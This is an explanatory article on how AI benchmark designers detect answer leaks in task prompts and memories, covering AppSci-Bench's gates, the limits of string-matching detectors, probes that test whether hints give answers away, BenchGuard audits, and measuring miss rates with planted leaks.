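A leak check can report nothing because the prompts are clean or because it can't recognise the leaks in them. In the forecasting test, reviewers read 1,000 results that the check had passed, which put a rough limit on how much it missed. Most of the other projects described so far counted their check's warnings, and sometimes the false alarms among them, but have no estimate of how many leaks it missed.

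### Four gates before a scored run

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices. The tested model, or builder, starts with a vague request and has to find out the details by questioning a simulated customer, a second language model that has the company's rules. The finished agent then handles new cases. The builder must not see those cases or their answers, and it must not get the rules without asking.

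Each of the seven tasks has to pass four gates before any scored run, whether by a model or by a person.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1 | A program scans an earlier run for leaks, and a person reads the record of that run |
| R2 | The designers have closed every leak reported at R1 |
| R3 | The builder does not recognise the benchmark that the task came from |
| R4 | Nothing in the builder's workspace answers the questions it should put to the customer |

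R3 matters because two of the tasks come from an existing benchmark, τ³-bench, and a third reuses 30 questions from another, CRMArena. A builder that recognised them might recall rules or answers from its training. For R4, a separate experiment suggests how much a leak could raise scores. When Srivastava and colleagues put all the requirements into the task description, the main score rose by 7 to 20 points in each of four comparisons. They did not test whether these gains exceed the normal variation between builds.

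The R1 program searches for listed strings, or markers, in everything the builder could read during the run, including its workspace files, the record of model calls and the event log. It sorts the markers into three classes: `mounted_privileged_file`, `eval_pointer_leak` and `context_leak`. Judging by their names, these cover a restricted file in the workspace, a reference to the hidden test cases, and restricted information in the model's context.

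Across the seven tasks, the scan produced 348 hits. A person read each one in context and found no real leak. The only cause the paper names for these false alarms is the phrase "ground truth", which builders use for the right answers to practice cases they make up to test their agents.

### What 348 false alarms cost

The researchers deliberately made the scan oversensitive. This is reasonable when a person judges every hit, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to read. The paper doesn't report how long the review took, but at a minute per hit it would have taken just under six hours. A missed leak could waste far more time. Seven models built each task three times with an optimisation step and three times without it, so a leak discovered afterwards in one task could spoil 42 builds, each with a limit of three hours.

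The same project has a second scan that stops the run if it finds any match. Before the builder starts, a program copies the permitted fields of the task description and searches the copy for markers. Stopping automatically is practical here because the text is short and the designers wrote it. The R1 scan also covers text that the builder wrote, so an automatic stop there would have blocked tasks that contained no leak.

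The 348 hits show that the scan was running and that its markers occur in the text, but not that it would catch a real leak, because it hasn't caught one yet. A person reading the hits may also tire after dismissing 300 in a row and look less carefully at the next.

The results would be easier to interpret if matches in text the builder received were counted separately from matches in text it wrote. "Ground truth" in a file from the designers is much more suspicious than the same words in the builder's own practice cases. The builder's writing still needs some attention, because a remark about an answer file may be the first sign that the builder has found one.

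Some revealing names may not be on the list. One of the project's log files is called `events-usersim.jsonl`, and a builder that saw this name could work out that its customer was a simulator. The designers prevented this by giving the builder access only to its own log files instead of the whole folder.

### An answer hidden by punctuation

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector with a known defect. The researchers, a different group from the one that audited SWE-bench, measured how much a stored memory helps a model answer a later question. The memories are web pages that an agent visited, stored either in full or as a shorter version written by a model that never sees the questions. Memories are meant to supply answers, so an answer in a memory is not a fault here. But the researchers have to know which questions each memory answers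 to compare its effect on those questions with its effect on others.

Their detector gives the text of a memory to the benchmark's own scoring program, as if it were a model's reply. If the program would mark it correct, the memory contains the answer. This saves writing a second definition of a correct answer, but the detector also inherits any faults in the scoring program. The program deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so a word can become attached to its neighbour, as in this invented example:

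```
Expected answer:             in review
Text in the memory:          status="In review" owner="Maya"

Punctuation deleted:         statusin review ownermaya
Punctuation made a space:    status in review owner maya
```

Deleting the punctuation joins "in" to the text next to it, so the program misses "in review". Ordinary sentences rarely cause this problem because they usually have a space beside the punctuation. But the stored pages are in a format that describes each page's structure to software, with many quotation marks and equals signs.

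Replacing punctuation with spaces would fix this example but could break others. The number "1,700" would become "1 700" and no longer match "1700", a case that deletion handles correctly. A detector could try both methods and flag the text if either finds a match. This would cause some extra false alarms, since deletion also turns "3.5" into "35".

Yang and colleagues therefore call all their leak rates lower bounds. The defect may also affect their main result, because they used the same scoring program to decide which questions had answers in each memory. On average, a memory raised the success rate by 33 percentage points more on those questions than on similar questions whose answers the program had not found in it. If the program missed some answers, the memory also contained answers to a few of the comparison questions, and the true difference is probably larger.

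A second check found helpful memories that the string search had not selected. A language model read each question and memory, without the correct answer, and judged whether the memory contained the information needed. Of the 42 pairs it picked, the string search had selected only 10. On the other 32, adding the memory raised the tested model's accuracy from 15.6% to 50.0%. The string search may have missed these memories because they stated the answer in other words, or it may have excluded them because it skips any answer found in more than eight memories. The researchers didn't record how many of them contained the exact answer, so the reason is unclear.

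The language model picked only 10 of the 266 pairs that the string search had selected, so it could not replace the search. Using both checks finds more than either one alone, but their agreement on a few pairs is weak evidence of how many leaks both missed.

### "Undecidable" instead of "clean"

The benchmark has 451 questions. For 156 of them, a language model judges the reply, so the detector can't look for the answer without calling a model. Yang and colleagues record these questions as undecidable rather than clean. They also keep 69 multiple-choice questions out of the overall leak rate because the answers are only one to five characters long, and a search for "B" would match almost any page.

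Such coincidences are common. Without the limit of eight memories per answer, the search matched each of the 1,889 memories to between 18 and 91 questions. The researchers compared how often an early version of their detector flagged memories that were paired with a question and memories that weren't. The rates were almost equal, which showed that the detector was useless. This comparison is an easy way to test a detector because it doesn't require any known leaks.

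A programmer can accidentally record undecidable questions as clean. This happens easily if a function returns `False` both when it finds no leak and when it can't perform the check. Suppose the detector can check 295 of the 451 questions and finds a leak in 30. The function would then return `False` for 421 questions, including 156 that it couldn't check.

| Treatment of the other 156 questions | Leak rate |
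|---|---|
| Left out | 10% |
| Counted as clean | 7% |
| Counted as leaks | 41% |

The 10% rate covers only the questions the detector could check. The rate for the whole set could be from 7% to 41%, or higher if the detector missed leaks among the 295.

### Hints that never state the answer

A hint can make the answer easy to guess without stating it. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) looked for such hints by testing whether other models could guess the answer from them.

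A small model was trained to write a hint for each multiple-choice question about an image. A larger model receives the hint with the question and the image. The hint should direct the larger model to the relevant part of the image without giving the answer. Leaks were a serious risk because GPT-5 had been given the correct answers when it wrote the training hints.

One image shows three people in a fire department vehicle, and the model has to say who they are. Claude 4.5 Haiku first chose "firefighters". The hint was to check for uniforms or casual summer clothes, and to focus on the people instead of the truck's lettering. The model then gave the correct answer, "visitors". A search for "visitors" would flag the hint because it names both groups, even though naming both doesn't by itself favour either answer. The advice about the lettering arguably does favour "visitors", but a string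 search can't detect that.

The researchers read 100 hints and found none that revealed or implied the answer. If 3% of all hints did so, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20.

A larger test used small text classifiers, called probes, trained to predict which of the four options was correct. One version of each probe received only the options, and the other also received the hint. Neither received the image or the question. If the hints gave away answers, the second version should do better. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

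| Probe | Options only | With Claude hints | With Gemini hints | With GPT-5 Nano hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text encoder, linear classifier | 24.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Fixed text encoder, small neural network | 25.7% | 23.6% | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Encoder and network trained together | 27.4% | 28.6% | 23.9% | 30.5% |

None of the hints produced a significant improvement. These probes could not recover the answers, but a more capable reader might. The 95% interval for the highest figure, 30.5%, runs from 22.9% to 37.3%, so the test doesn't rule out a gain of several points. The probes also weren't given the question, and a hint about uniforms means more to a reader who knows the question is about who the people are.

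The probes might have failed to detect even an openly stated answer. The encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and the probe uses them to pick one of four positions. To use a stated answer, it must match a phrase in the hint to one of the options, which may be difficult from a single summary of the text. Hou and colleagues could test this with the explanations they trained the same small model to write in another experiment, since those often state the answer. If the probes also fail on the explanations, their failure on the hints is not evidence against a leak.

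The researchers also tried stronger readers by giving the three larger models the question and options without the image, with and without the hint. On the main benchmark, A-OKVQA, the hint raised the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku from 50.8% to 53.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 49.0% to 53.5%, and GPT-5 Nano from 50.7% to 54.4%. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 6.3 points. The hints therefore contain a cue that works without the image, which the probes had missed.

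Hou and colleagues call the cue mild, noting that accuracy without the image stays 24 to 44 points below accuracy with both image and hint, but most of that gap could come from the image itself. A better comparison is with the small model that writes the hints, which answers 77.6% of the questions correctly when it sees the image. If every hint revealed its answer, a model that used the hints well could approach 77.6% without the image. The hints moved the three models only 9% to 16% of the way to that level.

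That effect is small but may not be negligible. The hint improved GPT-5 Nano's accuracy by 3.75 points both with and without the image. The model makes about three times as many errors without the image, so it has more to gain from a weak cue, and the two gains may have different causes. The cue probably explains some of the hints' benefit, but not all.

### Models that look for faults in a benchmark

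A language model can also check the files that define a task for faults before any agent attempts it. In April 2026, Tu, Wang and colleagues presented BenchGuard in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*. BenchGuard gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment. The model looks for inconsistencies between these, such as instructions that name one data file when the solution reads another, and cites evidence for each finding so that an expert can check it.

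Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already reviewed. The experts had corrected 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 separate issues.

| Auditor | Issues matched exactly | Findings to read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 of 24 | 66 |
| Five models together | 20 of 24 | 383 |

Running all five models cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. Using five models instead of one caught seven more of the known issues but produced nearly six times as many findings, some of them duplicates. The researchers spent less than an hour, or about 13 seconds per finding, sorting the 272 findings that matched no expert correction. They judged 24 of these to be strong possible faults and, after merging duplicates, were left with five separate problems.

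The experts had also missed some faults that the models found. In one task, the reference solution leaves out two samples, with no mention of this in the instructions, and all five models reported it. Human review is therefore a useful standard for measuring a detector, but it doesn't provide a complete list of faults.

BenchGuard did even better on ScienceAgentBench, where the five models together matched 11 of 12 confirmed faults exactly. But the researchers had found those 12 faults through their own auditing, and the benchmark's creators confirmed them afterwards. Such a list can't reveal a kind of fault that the method always misses, so the bioinformatics result is more informative.

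Neither result shows how well BenchGuard finds prompt leaks. None of its 14 fault categories covers leakage. It also checks mainly for inconsistencies between parts of a task, and a leaked answer is consistent with the reference solution. A designer could add a leakage category and a list of the text the tested model will see, but would then have to test the new version separately.

### Planted leaks

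One way to test a detector is to give it prompts with deliberately planted leaks. In a simple version of this by Yang and colleagues, the detector must pass 17 test cases before an audit can proceed. Some contain leaks it must catch, and others are clean text it must not flag. Two contain leaks it is known to miss. These stay in the set as a record, and any repair to the scoring program will show up as a change in their results.

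These cases show that the detector still behaves as expected, but they don't measure how often it misses leaks. The following procedure is a proposal for measuring that. An auditor would copy the clean prompts, add many leaks of several kinds, run the detector without changing it, and calculate a separate miss rate for each kind:

miss rate = planted leaks that the detector missed ÷ planted leaks

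For the invoice test from the beginning, where the model must use the newer signature of `send_invoice`, the planted leaks might look like this:

| Kind of leak | What the auditor adds |
|---|---|
| Listed word | `old` above the two-input signature |
| Listed word beside punctuation | `status="old"` |
| Paraphrase | "the version we moved to in March" |
| Identifier | `inv-07-v1` and `inv-07-v2` |
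| Order | the current version last in every item |

A single miss rate for all kinds of leak would mostly reflect the auditor's choice of examples. If a detector catches every listed word and no paraphrases, its miss rate is 17% on a set of 50 listed words and 10 paraphrases, but 83% on a set of 10 listed words and 50 paraphrases. Real leaks from earlier versions of a test make good examples because they show which mistakes the designers tend to make.

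The number of planted leaks also affects how precisely the test can estimate the detector's miss rate. If the detector catches all 60 planted leaks, a miss rate above about 5% is unlikely, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 forecasting results. Lowering that limit to 1% requires catching all of about 300 leaks.

Someone other than the detector's author should write the planted leaks, because the author will tend to think of words already on the list. The auditor should add the leaks to the stored records where possible, so that they pass through the template and the rest of the software. A leak added directly to the scanned fields would not reveal that the scan had overlooked a field, as the designers of the recipe test overlooked their success criteria. All the planted leaks must stay in the copy, away from the final evaluation prompts.

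The same method can show whether the tested model would notice a leak. Yang and colleagues put a unique code into a memory within a prompt of about 27,000 tokens (pieces of text) and asked the model for it. The model gave the code in all 22 trials where the prompt contained it, and in none of the 17 where it did not.

Planted leaks could also test the people who review a detector's hits. If somebody had mixed ten real leaks into the 348 false alarms in the AppSci-Bench scan, the number the reviewer caught would show how reliable the review was.
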